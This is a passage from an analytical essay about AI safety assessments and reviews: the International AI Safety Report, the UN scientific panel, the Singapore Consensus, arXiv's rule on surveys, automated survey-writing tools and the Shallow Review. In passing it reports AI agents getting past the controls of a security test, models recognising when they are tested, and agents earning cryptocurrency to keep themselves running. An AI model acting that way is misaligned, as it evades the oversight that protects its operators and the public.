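The Key Updates are separate documents, so someone who downloads only the January 2025 report will miss what they added and still think of agents mainly as something companies were investing in. Bengio picked out the rapid rise of autonomous agents when the moderator of a February 2026 summit session asked what had changed between the editions, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

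The same reader would not know that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra protection during 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The reader would also underestimate how many companies have published plans for managing severe risks. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), at least 12 had done so by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year, but outsiders find these commitments hard to verify.

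### Assessments on other timetables

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes much less often. It convenes a new panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. The panels reported in 2016, 2021 and November 2026. The 2021 report came out 14 months before ChatGPT and was still the latest edition four years after ChatGPT's release.

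If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in one year and about 380-fold in five. At that rate, a report published every five years can't be a guide to current systems, and someone choosing a research project in 2025 would have had little use for the AI100 edition then available. AI100 is better suited to slower questions, such as how schools or courts adapt to AI, and three reports at equal intervals let a historian compare what experts expected with what happened.

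The UN panel plans to report about once a year and publish short thematic briefs in between. Its 40 members issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page, the next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York that May. Like the International Report, the panel does not prescribe policy. Its scope is much broader and includes agriculture, culture, child safety and human rights, so it covers several topics that Bengio's team dropped.

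The panel has also commented on events between reports. In September 2026 it responded to an incident in which AI agents got past the controls of a security test. IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) lists the weaknesses the panel identified, including poor network isolation and monitoring. Such a comment can reach readers within weeks, but it concerns one event and does not identify which statements in the July report need to change. The Key Updates have the same defect, because they add new evidence by subject and readers have to find the earlier statements it affects.

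### Criticism of the International Report

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a 2025 response to the first report, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued that the report's focus on technical risks and remedies was too narrow and made useful policy debate harder. Dobbe works in system safety, the engineering discipline that studies accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and power plants. In that discipline, safety depends on how technology, people and organisations interact, so testing a model alone cannot establish it. Dobbe acknowledged that the report mentions the need for system safety methods.

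The first report's contents list partly supports him. Its chapter on remedies is titled "Technical approaches to risk management", and apart from one section on societal challenges, it deals mostly with assessing, training and monitoring AI systems. For a reader from law or sociology, this emphasis matters more than an outdated benchmark score because it suggests that their discipline has little to contribute.

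The report's team do not seem to have answered Dobbe in print, but they listed him among the informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. The chapter is now called "Risk management" and has sections on institutional challenges, company and government practice, and society's resilience. It is unclear whether his review prompted the change. He might still object, since he wanted researchers to study technical and social factors together, and the new chapter mostly treats them in separate sections.

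In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made a more general complaint, calling other expert assessments valuable but limited by their geographical mandate, their "sectoral perspective" or a lack of continuity. It did not name the International Report, though the point about perspective would apply to an assessment that covers only emerging risks. In the 2026 edition, Bengio had already defended the narrower scope, saying that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high and that the report would complement the UN panel's work. This division of labour is reasonable for governments, which receive both documents, but a newcomer who picks up only one needs to know that the other exists.

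## The Singapore Consensus: who writes the shared priorities, and how they changed in a year

The International AI Safety Report assesses evidence but does not set research priorities. Singapore's government has twice convened experts to agree on these priorities. After the first meeting, in April 2025, Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists technical research that they hoped companies and countries would support even while competing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) revised the list after a second meeting in May 2026. Its third lead writer was Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

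### How the organisers wrote it

In 2025 an eight-member planning committee circulated a draft to the participants. The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark of MIT, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The draft drew on the International Report and 13 other sources, including the alignment surveys by Anwar and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, and research plans from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds.

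The 2026 edition followed much the same procedure, with participants from 13 countries. All eight committee members stayed and six more joined, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei appear among the contributors for the first time.

In both editions, the listed contributors are the participants, and neither edition explains how the organisers decided whom to invite. Only about a third of the people listed in 2025 returned in 2026, a much higher turnover than the committee's.

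### What a contributor agrees to

Contributors commit themselves to very little. They take part as individuals, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers. Neither edition reports a vote or how many people supported each item. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by the Singapore hosts on the OECD's AI website, presents the list as the shared priorities of over 100 experts. The procedure can't establish that the experts all share these priorities, because someone who never commented on a paragraph counts the same as someone who proposed it.

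"Priorities" is also a strong word for what the contributors agreed on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a high level of agreement in its conclusion but acknowledges that "not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize" the research. A student can learn from the Consensus that a varied group considers a topic worth studying, but not that the topic matters more than the others on the list.

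This way of reaching agreement favours long lists. Suppose that any one of 100 participants could block a statement, and that each had an independent 2% chance of objecting to it. The statement would survive with probability

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The actual procedure is less strict, because the writers decided how to handle each comment. But they can usually satisfy a critic by adding a topic or softening a sentence, whereas any ranking would disappoint most participants.

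Other fields often use the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see how the group answered and then rate them again. The organisers can publish the share who agreed with each statement, so readers can tell near-unanimity from a narrow majority. Tegmark and colleagues recommend the method for assessing AI risks, but they did not use it for their own list.

### From three areas to four

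The 2025 edition covers three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It follows the principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection in case one fails. Only one paragraph, at the end of the third area, discusses preparing society for failures that get through every layer.

In 2026 this subject, societal resilience, became a fourth area with about six pages. Casper and Mindermann explain that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. For example, new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Models that anyone can download were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users can remove their safeguards.

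| Change in 2026 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Added, or given a section of their own | Models that recognise when someone is testing them; downloadable models; AI agents and how they interact; AI companies' internal use of their own models |
| Moved | Monitoring of AI use across society, from control to resilience; models' written reasoning, from verification to control |
| Merged or shortened | The science of measurement; systems with mathematical guarantees of safety |
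| Dropped from the main report as separate topics | Editing particular facts or habits in a model; protection against distillation; model organisms; corrigibility |

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Model organisms are models with a flaw that researchers add deliberately to test whether safety methods can find it. Corrigibility is a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down. A new companion report on AI agents still covers part of this subject.

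Unlike the main report, the companion report covers current practice as well as research questions, because companies were already deploying agents and doubts about reliability and security were holding back adoption. The organisers set out ten principles, such as least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task requires) and interruptibility. They warn that some principles have much better evidence than others, and that those for groups of agents are still being researched.

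The updated Singapore Consensus explains what was added but not what was dropped. Distillation may have been left out because American and Chinese companies have conflicting interests in it, and the document is about common ground. But model editing was dropped too, and it involves no such conflict, so the reason may just have been a lack of space.

New results led to some of the changes. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues wrote that a few dozen steps of further training could often undo the safeguards in a downloadable model. By 2026 the best methods withstood several hundred steps. In one experiment, removing texts about biological hazards from the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as the usual methods applied after training did, so data filtering became one of the main recommendations for downloadable models.

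Elsewhere the revision kept some old evidence. Both editions contain the judgement that "current capabilities remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". In July 2026 Casper and Mindermann still supported it with the January 2025 International Report, whose evidence ended in December 2024 and so could not show whether the judgement was still correct. A few lines later, they discuss agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and fears that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species on the internet.

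When the first edition appeared, Singapore AISI (2025) called it "a living document" on a web page of the same title and said it still welcomed views. The 2026 edition followed 14 months later as a separate document, so the Consensus is closer to an annual report than to a living review.

### The same names on several reports

The table shows who steered or wrote the Singapore Consensus and also worked on at least one of three earlier documents.

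| Person | *Foundational Challenges* (2024) | *Open Problems* (2025) | International Report (January 2025) | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Casper | Author | Author | Writer | Writing coordinator 2025, lead writer 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Author | – | Chair | Committee, both editions |
| Tegan Maharaj | Author | – | – | Committee, both editions |
| Max Tegmark | – | Author | – | Committee, both editions; writing coordinator 2025 |
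| Sören Mindermann | – | – | Scientific lead | Writing coordinator 2025, lead writer 2026 |
| Kwan Yee Ng | – | – | Writer | Contributor 2025, writing coordinator 2026 |
| Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang | – | – | Senior advisers | Committee, both editions |
| Andrew Yao | – | – | Senior adviser | Committee 2026 |

The sponsors are more varied than the authors.

| Document | Who commissioned, convened or supported it |
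|---|---|
| *Foundational Challenges* | No commissioning body; researchers at the University of Cambridge led the work |
| *Open Problems* | Schmidt Sciences, through Apollo Research |
| International Report | Countries at the Bletchley summit called for it; the UK government provides the secretariat |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government; the 2026 secretariat also had staff from Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute |

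Of these sponsors, the Future of Life Institute has taken the strongest public position. The American non-profit, which Tegmark co-founded, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Seven people named in the 2026 edition list it as an affiliation, compared with two for Anthropic and one each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Both editions also reprint a diagram from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, another of the institute's founders. The diagram presents artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The essay argues against building such systems, but the Consensus credits it without mentioning that argument, so a newcomer could easily take the diagram for a neutral definition.

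Casper and Mindermann hope that the Consensus can "inform research funding". Neither edition names a funding programme that has adopted its priorities, so it is unclear whether they have affected any grants. Funders did contribute to the Consensus. Michael Belinsky of Schmidt Sciences took part in 2025, and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, took part in 2026.

### Scarce expertise or a single viewpoint

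The overlap may exist because few people can do this work. A lead writer has to follow research on training, security, interpretability and monitoring, and has to be acceptable to governments that distrust one another. Overlap also keeps the terms consistent. Both editions take their definition of general-purpose AI from the International Report, so readers can move easily between the documents. By contrast, different authors soon used "backward alignment" to mean two different things.

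The same people may also carry the same views from one report to the next, and readers may mistake repetition for confirmation. The texts partly support this, since the 2025 draft drew on the International Report and *Foundational Challenges* and may have inherited any view it shares with them.

Some of the committee members' own projects also appear among the examples of useful research. One is Bengio's "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would estimate whether an agent's next action is safe, without acting in the world itself. Another is a study from Tegmark's group at MIT on how reliably weaker systems could oversee stronger ones. The 2026 edition kept both examples.

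One change since 2025 suggests that the committee was not only promoting its own work, though. In 2025, AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety had their own section, which relied largely on a paper by Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers the idea within a short section on verification and acknowledges that current methods are not common or practical for the most advanced systems.

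### The divide between safety and ethics

Looking at who is missing can also test the two explanations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 6,442 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified papers and authors by the keywords of each field. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, as did 73.5% of those involving a safety researcher and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher.

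The total can be higher than both of its parts because a collaboration across the divide counts once in the total but lowers both of the other shares. For each such collaboration, the shares imply 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, and

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

If the same people had picked their co-authors at random, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one field, so the divide is substantial.

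The division between the two fields is also less clear than the headline figure suggests, because about 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both. The calculation above has no third group for these authors, so the study must have either left them out of the figure or assigned each of them to one field.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide. They measured co-authorship rather than citations, which they consider a noisier signal, so their results don't rule out that researchers read the other field's work more often than they contribute to it.

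The study weakens the argument that qualified people are scarce. It found 4,564 people with at least two papers on safety or ethics, a large pool for a committee of 14, even if few of them have written for governments.

Deborah Raji, Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, all known for work on the social effects of AI, took part in the January 2025 International Report but are not on the author list of either edition of the Singapore Consensus. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing AI systems for bias and other social harms, contributed to both editions, so the Singapore meetings did not exclude this field. The organisers may have invited others who declined.

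Roytburg and Miller say the International Report largely neglects bias and fairness. The criticism is too harsh for the January 2025 edition, which has a section on bias, but fits the narrower 2026 edition better.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus pays somewhat more attention to harms that people already suffer. For policymakers, it sorts its priorities into seven areas, including sexual images of children and the mental health of chatbot users, but none is about discrimination, privacy or lost jobs. The new areas follow recent incidents, while discrimination by AI systems, which ethics researchers have documented for many years, gets only brief mentions. In one of these, Casper and Mindermann cite ethics researchers' warning that technical ways of balancing people's values can distract from bias and unequal power.

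The Consensus's priorities also differ from what safety researchers publish. *Whose Safety?* found that interpretability, attacks on models to expose their weaknesses, and alignment training made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers it identified. Only 28 were mainly about controlling untrusted AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, all of which the Consensus treats as important. The committee may have found a real gap, but the count leaves out preprints and work posted on company websites.

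The same study found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this difference arises because the study classified most research on social bias as ethics and used only titles and abstracts. About 1% of safety papers included a study with human participants, compared with about 10% of ethics papers. The Consensus now calls for trials of how chatbots affect users' mental health, and psychologists who want to run them will find few examples in the safety literature.

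## arXiv's 2025 rule on surveys and the rise of machine-written reviews

Unlike the Singapore Consensus, which had a government to publicise it, the surveys by Sharkey, Anwar, Ji, Rai and their colleagues first reached readers as preprints on arXiv. On 31 October 2025, arXiv stopped considering new surveys in computer science, the category that holds most technical AI safety research, unless a journal or conference has already peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors must send proof of this. The same rule applies to position papers, which argue for an opinion. Review by a workshop, a smaller meeting usually attached to a conference, is generally not enough.

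### Why arXiv changed its practice

arXiv's volunteer moderators check whether each submission is in scope and in the right category, but they do not peer-review it. The technology news site 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, which language models had made easy to write. arXiv described many of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies". According to The Decoder, an AI news site, surveys had once been rare and good. arXiv wanted its moderators to spend their time on new research rather than surveys.

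arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of an old policy. Surveys and position papers had never been among its official content types, and moderators had let them in at their own discretion, when the subject was of scholarly interest and they knew the researcher. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, call it a change of policy in practice, which seems right, since authors who could post a survey in September 2025 could no longer do so in November.

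The announcement confused some people. 404 Media corrected the first version of its article, which gave the impression that arXiv would refuse any computer science paper still under review. The rule does not affect ordinary research papers.

### How many surveys are machine-written

arXiv gave no figures for machine-written surveys, so Elazar and Antoniak produced some. They used a language model to sort arXiv papers into reviews (including position papers) and other papers, judging by title and abstract. Then they applied two detectors. Pangram, a commercial program, classifies each paper separately. The Alpha estimator looks at the adjectives in a whole collection and estimates what share of it a language model wrote.

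| Computer science papers on arXiv, 2025 | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number posted | About 12,000 | About 141,000 |
| Machine-written share, Pangram | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Machine-written share, Alpha | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| Estimated number of machine-written papers | 4,783 | 26,801 |

Reviews were more likely to be machine-written, but they made up only about 8% of the papers, so most of the machine-written papers were ordinary research. Pangram's percentages would give about 5,200 machine-written reviews and 32,900 machine-written research papers, which doesn't quite match the last row. With either set of figures, there were between five and seven machine-written research papers for every machine-written review.

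Both detectors have weaknesses. When Elazar and Antoniak tried Alpha on papers from before ChatGPT, it wrongly attributed 13.1% of reviews to a language model but only 1.9% of other papers, so they had to correct for this. They also ran Pangram on the full text of papers it had flagged from the abstract, and it confirmed only 57.9% of them. Neither detector can tell a paper that a model wrote from one that a model polished for an author with weak English.

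Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. But arXiv can hardly stop accepting new research, and moderators can apply the rule without judging a survey's quality.

More important for AI safety, Elazar and Antoniak also found that reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of the papers they sampled in Computers and Society, compared with 5.7% in Machine Learning and 2.4% in Computer Vision. When they used subject labels from OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research, "Safety Research" had the highest share, at 59.7%. That label does not match AI safety exactly, and a manual check of 20 papers found two with the wrong topic. They write that arXiv could "censor" nearly half of Computers and Society, but that word is too strong because authors can still post those papers after peer review. The delay will still mostly affect research on AI's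 social effects, which many safety surveys already leave out.

### The rule's first year

There seems to be no public count of the surveys that moderators have rejected. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on submissions rather than posted papers, but did not get it.

arXiv's total load has grown. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice the 20,569 of September 2024, and nearly 9,000 requests for support. On 1 October 2026 arXiv therefore limited authors in all subjects to two new submissions a month each. Rejected papers count towards the limit, according to Prachee Avasthi (2026), a biologist and advocate of open science, so someone who submits a survey without proof of peer review may use up one of their two submissions for the month.

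arXiv has also begun to punish careless use of language models. Authors who submit unchecked output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July.

Avasthi objects that arXiv now limits how much science enters the record to what its volunteers have time to handle. Avasthi argues that researchers who use AI can get from a question to a result in days, and that the system should adapt to them. Avasthi drafted the essay with Claude and disclosed it, a use that a detector might count against an author.

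Experience at conferences and journals offers some support for arXiv's worries. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) to its 2026 position-paper track without review for breaking its policy on AI use. It asked for evidence that people had worked substantially on another 123. At the journal TMLR, the editor Nihar Shah invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were heading for rejection without review, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

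### Early-career authors

The rule applies equally to all researchers and ends an advantage that well-known ones had, but in practice it is harder on those who are less known. A well-known group can post a survey on its own website and expect people to read it, while a doctoral student's survey may have no readers until arXiv lists it.

More generally, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern, but "new authors get a closer look".

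Peer review has become harder to obtain. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the main language processing conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), authors have had to supply a qualified reviewer or chair for each submission since October, and submissions without one enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. A student writing a first survey without a senior co-author is likely to end up in the lottery. The service plans to mentor people who don't yet qualify as reviewers, but that will take time.

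### What eight months would have cost

Sharkey and colleagues posted *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* on 27 January 2025, and TMLR published it that September. Under the present rule, arXiv's readers would have waited about eight months for it. They would have waited about five months for *Foundational Challenges*, by Anwar and colleagues, which was posted in April 2024 and published that September.

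The eight months may include time before the authors submitted the paper, and authors who need peer review first would presumably submit sooner. But both surveys succeeded, and a survey that one journal rejects after six months and another accepts after six more reaches arXiv a year late.

A delay of this length can change what a survey is useful for. *Open Problems* warned readers about the limits of sparse autoencoders two months before Google DeepMind published its negative results. Under the rule, the warning would have reached arXiv six months after those results. The survey would have gained little new evidence from the wait, since peer review added little recent work to it. Meanwhile, at the rate the UN panel estimates, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows between 2.2-fold and fourfold in eight months.

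TMLR is a natural choice for a long safety survey. It judges papers mainly on whether the claims are technically correct, though it expects surveys to do more than summarise. Reviewers get two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for a longer one, followed by two to four weeks of discussion with the authors. *Open Problems* is well over 12 pages, so the journal's nine-week target did not apply to it. Authors may use language models but must disclose this on the first page, and the editors expect the ideas and claims to come from people.

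TMLR is also under strain. It was closed to new submissions between 2 December 2025 and 5 January 2026, so authors who finished a survey a month after arXiv's announcement had to wait another month to submit it there. In 2026 it introduced annual quotas for authors and began supplementing each submission's human reviews with one AI-generated review that covers only technical soundness.

### Where a survey can appear first

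Authors can still publish a survey before peer review in several ways. An institute or company can put it on its own website, and anyone can post it on LessWrong, where specialists may criticise it in the comments within days. Many universities also have repositories. After arXiv's announcement, Stanford advertised its Digital Repository to computer scientists, offering an immediate DOI (a permanent identifier that other papers can cite), but the repository accepts deposits only from Stanford scholars.

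Submitting a survey to the journal TMLR also makes it public, because TMLR posts submissions on the website OpenReview during review. The journal hides the authors' names at that stage, so a newcomer who finds a survey there can't tell whether leading specialists or students wrote it.

These places are harder to search than arXiv, where a newcomer could find most technical surveys together, with every version dated. A web page may change without notice or disappear. Systematic reviews often leave out such sources, as *AI Safety for Everyone* left out the forums. If a survey later reaches arXiv, some papers will cite that version and others the original, so neither version's citation count will reflect how many people used the survey.

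The rule also makes a survey's arXiv date less informative. A first version dated January 2025 could not include evidence from after that month. Under the rule, the same text might be dated September 2025, and readers would have to look elsewhere to learn that its evidence was eight months older.

### How a program writes a survey

The technology that prompted arXiv's rule could also make human surveys less necessary, if it could write good ones on request. Researchers have built many systems to write surveys, and most follow roughly the same steps as AutoSurvey, an influential early system from 2024.

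The first step is retrieval. The system converts the requested topic and the abstract of every paper in a database into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the papers by

similarity = (q·d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the list for the topic and d the list for a paper. The result is close to 1 when the two point in the same direction. Some systems also follow citations from one paper to the next. *SurveyG* (2025), for instance, arranges papers in a graph of who cites whom, and uses it to plan the survey.

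Next, a language model reads the retrieved abstracts and proposes an outline. For each subsection, the system runs a narrower search of the database and gives the model the papers it finds. The model drafts the subsection from them and attaches a paper's identifier to each claim. A program then turns the identifiers into a reference list. Finally, the model revises the full draft, removing repetition and checking whether the cited papers support the text.

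A review-writing system that takes paper identifiers from a database should rarely cite a paper that does not exist, as a chatbot working from memory sometimes does. It can still cite a real paper for a finding that isn't in it. Its coverage of the field also depends on the database. A system that searches only arXiv would miss the blog post in which DeepMind announced its negative results on sparse autoencoders.

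### What the evaluations measure

Researchers evaluate these systems in two main ways, both of which use the terms "recall" and "precision". In *SurveyEval* (2025), citation recall is the share of a human survey's references that the generated survey also cites, and precision is the share of the generated survey's references that the human survey also cites. *DeepSurvey* (2026), following AutoSurvey, measures whether the citations support the text. Its recall is the share of claims that their citations support, and its precision is the share of cited papers that are relevant to the claim. A language model judges both support and relevance.

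The overlap measure gives a generated survey a lower score for citing papers that are too recent to appear in the human survey. Suppose a human survey cites 200 papers and a generated one cites 150, with 60 in common. Recall is 60/200 = 0.30 and precision is 60/150 = 0.40. If 30 of the other 90 papers in the generated survey appeared after the human authors stopped searching, they count as mistakes, although they may be the best reason for someone who wants an up-to-date survey to read it. Excluding those 30 papers would raise precision to 60/120 = 0.50.

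The same measure also rewards a system for copying the human authors' framing. If *Open Problems* were the reference, a generated survey that treated the evidence for neurons fairly would lose points for most of the papers it cited on them. *SurveyGen* (2025) usefully checks for invented references as well, but it too treats the human survey as the ground truth and counts how many of its key points the generated survey contains.

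*DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) makes a broader comparison with human surveys. It scored three systems, each with several language models, on surface qualities such as structure and on what it calls academic value. The systems' best surface scores were 4.41 for structure, 4.36 for relevance and 4.67 for coverage, while human surveys scored between 4.75 and 4.88 on the measures reported for them. The generated surveys fell further short on academic value. *DeepSurvey-Bench* concludes that the systems imitate the surface of a human survey well but struggle with its deeper value. Language models have improved a great deal since January 2026, so the gap may be much smaller now.

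Language models may also have helped write some of the surveys labeled "human". If they wrote even a fifth of the reviews posted in 2025, any benchmark that includes recent surveys is partly comparing machine-written reviews with each other. A careful evaluator would use surveys from before ChatGPT or ask the authors how they wrote theirs.

Evaluators often use a language model to do the scoring because specialists are expensive. *SurveyG* offers some evidence that this works. On ten topics, experts preferred its surveys to those of a rival system, SurveyForge, 64% of the time, and a model that compared them in pairs did so 72% of the time. On the quality of the content, the model agreed with the experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with one another. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 between the model and the experts and 0.71 between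 the experts themselves.

Human raters can also miss factual errors if nobody asks them to check the facts. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) has a stronger design than most, with annotators blindly comparing ten generated surveys with human-written ones on the same topics. But they judge coverage, structure and relevance, and a survey could do well on all three while misreporting half its sources.

*SurveyWeave* (2026) comes closest to the newcomer's situation. Three AI researchers rated how useful its surveys would be to a researcher "getting up to speed" on a topic, giving an average of 4.28 out of 5 and no score below 3. They completed only 25 of their 45 assigned ratings, each survey had one rater, and there were no human-written surveys for comparison. The organisers also assigned topics at random instead of by expertise. A rater who doesn't know the subject can tell whether a survey is clear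 and seems thorough, but will miss the same errors as a newcomer.

### Can an answer on request replace a survey?

For some purposes, a good AI system can already replace a survey. A newcomer who asks what a sparse autoencoder is, or which papers from the past six months discuss one, will get a quicker and more recent answer from it than from any survey in this field. The system can also explain the answer again in simpler terms, or adapt it for a lawyer or a physicist.

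Errors are the obvious risk, and a newcomer can catch some of them by opening the cited papers. If one citation in ten doesn't support its claim, checking ten at random gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one bad citation (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and checking 20 gives about an 88% chance. Human editing doesn't always prevent such errors, since invented entries also got into the *Shallow Review*.

Omissions are harder to catch, because there is no citation to open. A newcomer who asked an AI system in early 2025 for the leading ways to decompose a neural network would probably have received an answer much like the one in *Open Problems*, since a system that relies on the published literature picks up its consensus. The newcomer would have had to ask specifically for the case for neurons, which would have required already knowing that there was a dispute.

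A published survey is easier to correct than a private answer because many people read the same text and specialists can object to a particular sentence in public. Saphra and Wiegreffe's criticism, for example, led Rai and colleagues to change their definition of the field. When an AI system gives a thousand newcomers slightly different answers, no specialist sees most of them, and a correction to one answer doesn't reach the people who received the others.

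A survey and an AI system work better together. Someone who has read *Open Problems* can ask the system which of the survey's claims later papers dispute, and ask for the strongest paper on each side. The newcomer then has a fixed list of claims, written by people known to the field, and only a handful of papers to check.

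## The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety: an annual overview that considers going live

Writers at Arb Research use language models to collect and sort papers for the *Shallow Review*, but decide themselves what to include and how to divide the field. Readers can then post corrections in public comments.

Gavin Leech, one of Arb's founders, and a co-author who goes by Stag published the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, in 2023. Leech complained that existing maps of alignment research were mostly too old to guide anyone, and that the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why". He wanted people who had heard an exciting idea at a conference to be able to use the index to find out what became of it and who else was working on it. He admitted that it was unreadably long, and expected people to search it for keywords.

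The table compares the editions. Its count of agendas leaves out entries for whole organisations.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2023 | 29 December 2024 | 17 December 2025 |
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Research agendas | 48 | 47 | 74 |
| Time spent on each entry | Not stated | About an hour | About two hours |
| Funding | None at the time of writing | Donors on the website Manifund, and Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
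| Main division | Understanding models, controlling them, using AI to help, theory | The same, plus safety by design | Black-box methods, white-box methods and several smaller groups |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety research that also pays for many of the projects on the list, which is a mild conflict of interest. The entries don't grade the research, so the funder has little to gain from the wording of any one entry, but the writers still decide which projects count as an agenda.

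No 2026 edition had appeared by 5 December 2026. The last two editions came out in the second half of December, so this is not yet a sign of trouble.

### How the team made the 2025 edition

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. It came out 17 days after that period ended, whereas the median medical review comes out eight months after its last search.

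The team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, four people's collections of links, some conference pages and a year of Twitter. They used only public information. The methods section gives the number of links as more than 2,000 in one place and more than 3,000 in another. About 700 of these made it into the review, and the team added others by hand.

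A language model filtered the links for relevance and suggested an agenda for each. Arb Research told the model to filter cautiously, because nobody reading the filtered list could notice a paper it had removed. Arb Research found that this step systematically missed papers, so people rechecked and reclassified the filtered list. Arb Research also asked a model to build a whole new classification from the papers themselves, but was not satisfied with the result.

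Ten friends who work in AI safety read the roughly 80-page draft. The team then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best.

The entry on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, shows what a newcomer gets. It has a short description, an argument for why the work might make AI safer, the names of researchers and funders, one published critique and 18 papers or posts. It also gives the writers' estimate that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on the subject full time, and their guess at how hard an alignment problem the work could handle. This is a good start for someone looking for people to contact.

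The number of links grew from about 300 in the 2024 edition to about 800 a year later. The team say they searched harder and the field grew, by around 20% a year in their estimate. That growth alone would have raised 300 links to 360. The conference papers counted in *Whose Safety?* roughly doubled each year, and at that rate 300 links would have become about 620. The 2024 edition therefore had less than half the links that the later search would have found if the field grew at the team's rate, and nearly four fifths if it grew as fast as the conference papers. In either case, a newcomer who compared the two editions would overestimate how fast the field is growing.

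The number of papers under each agenda can mislead too. Sparse coding, the agenda that includes sparse autoencoders, has 44, second only to attacks on current models, which has 57. Pragmatic interpretability, the approach Google DeepMind's team had turned to, has three. Someone choosing between the two interpretability agendas by paper count would pick sparse coding, which DeepMind had given lower priority eight months before. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), had warned that "activity is not the same as progress".

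### How long a list of agendas stays usable

Of the 48 agendas in the 2023 edition, 38 were still on the active list a year later, some renamed or merged with others. Four of the ten no longer on the list had been projects of one or two people. The 2024 edition also gave 11 subjects or groups their own entries for the first time, including sparse autoencoders, which had been part of the entry on mechanistic interpretability.

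The 2025 edition is harder to compare because it is organised differently. It describes the new agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type", so entries named after a method mostly replaced those named after a research group. The matching below therefore relies partly on judgement.

| Position in the 2025 edition | Agendas from 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
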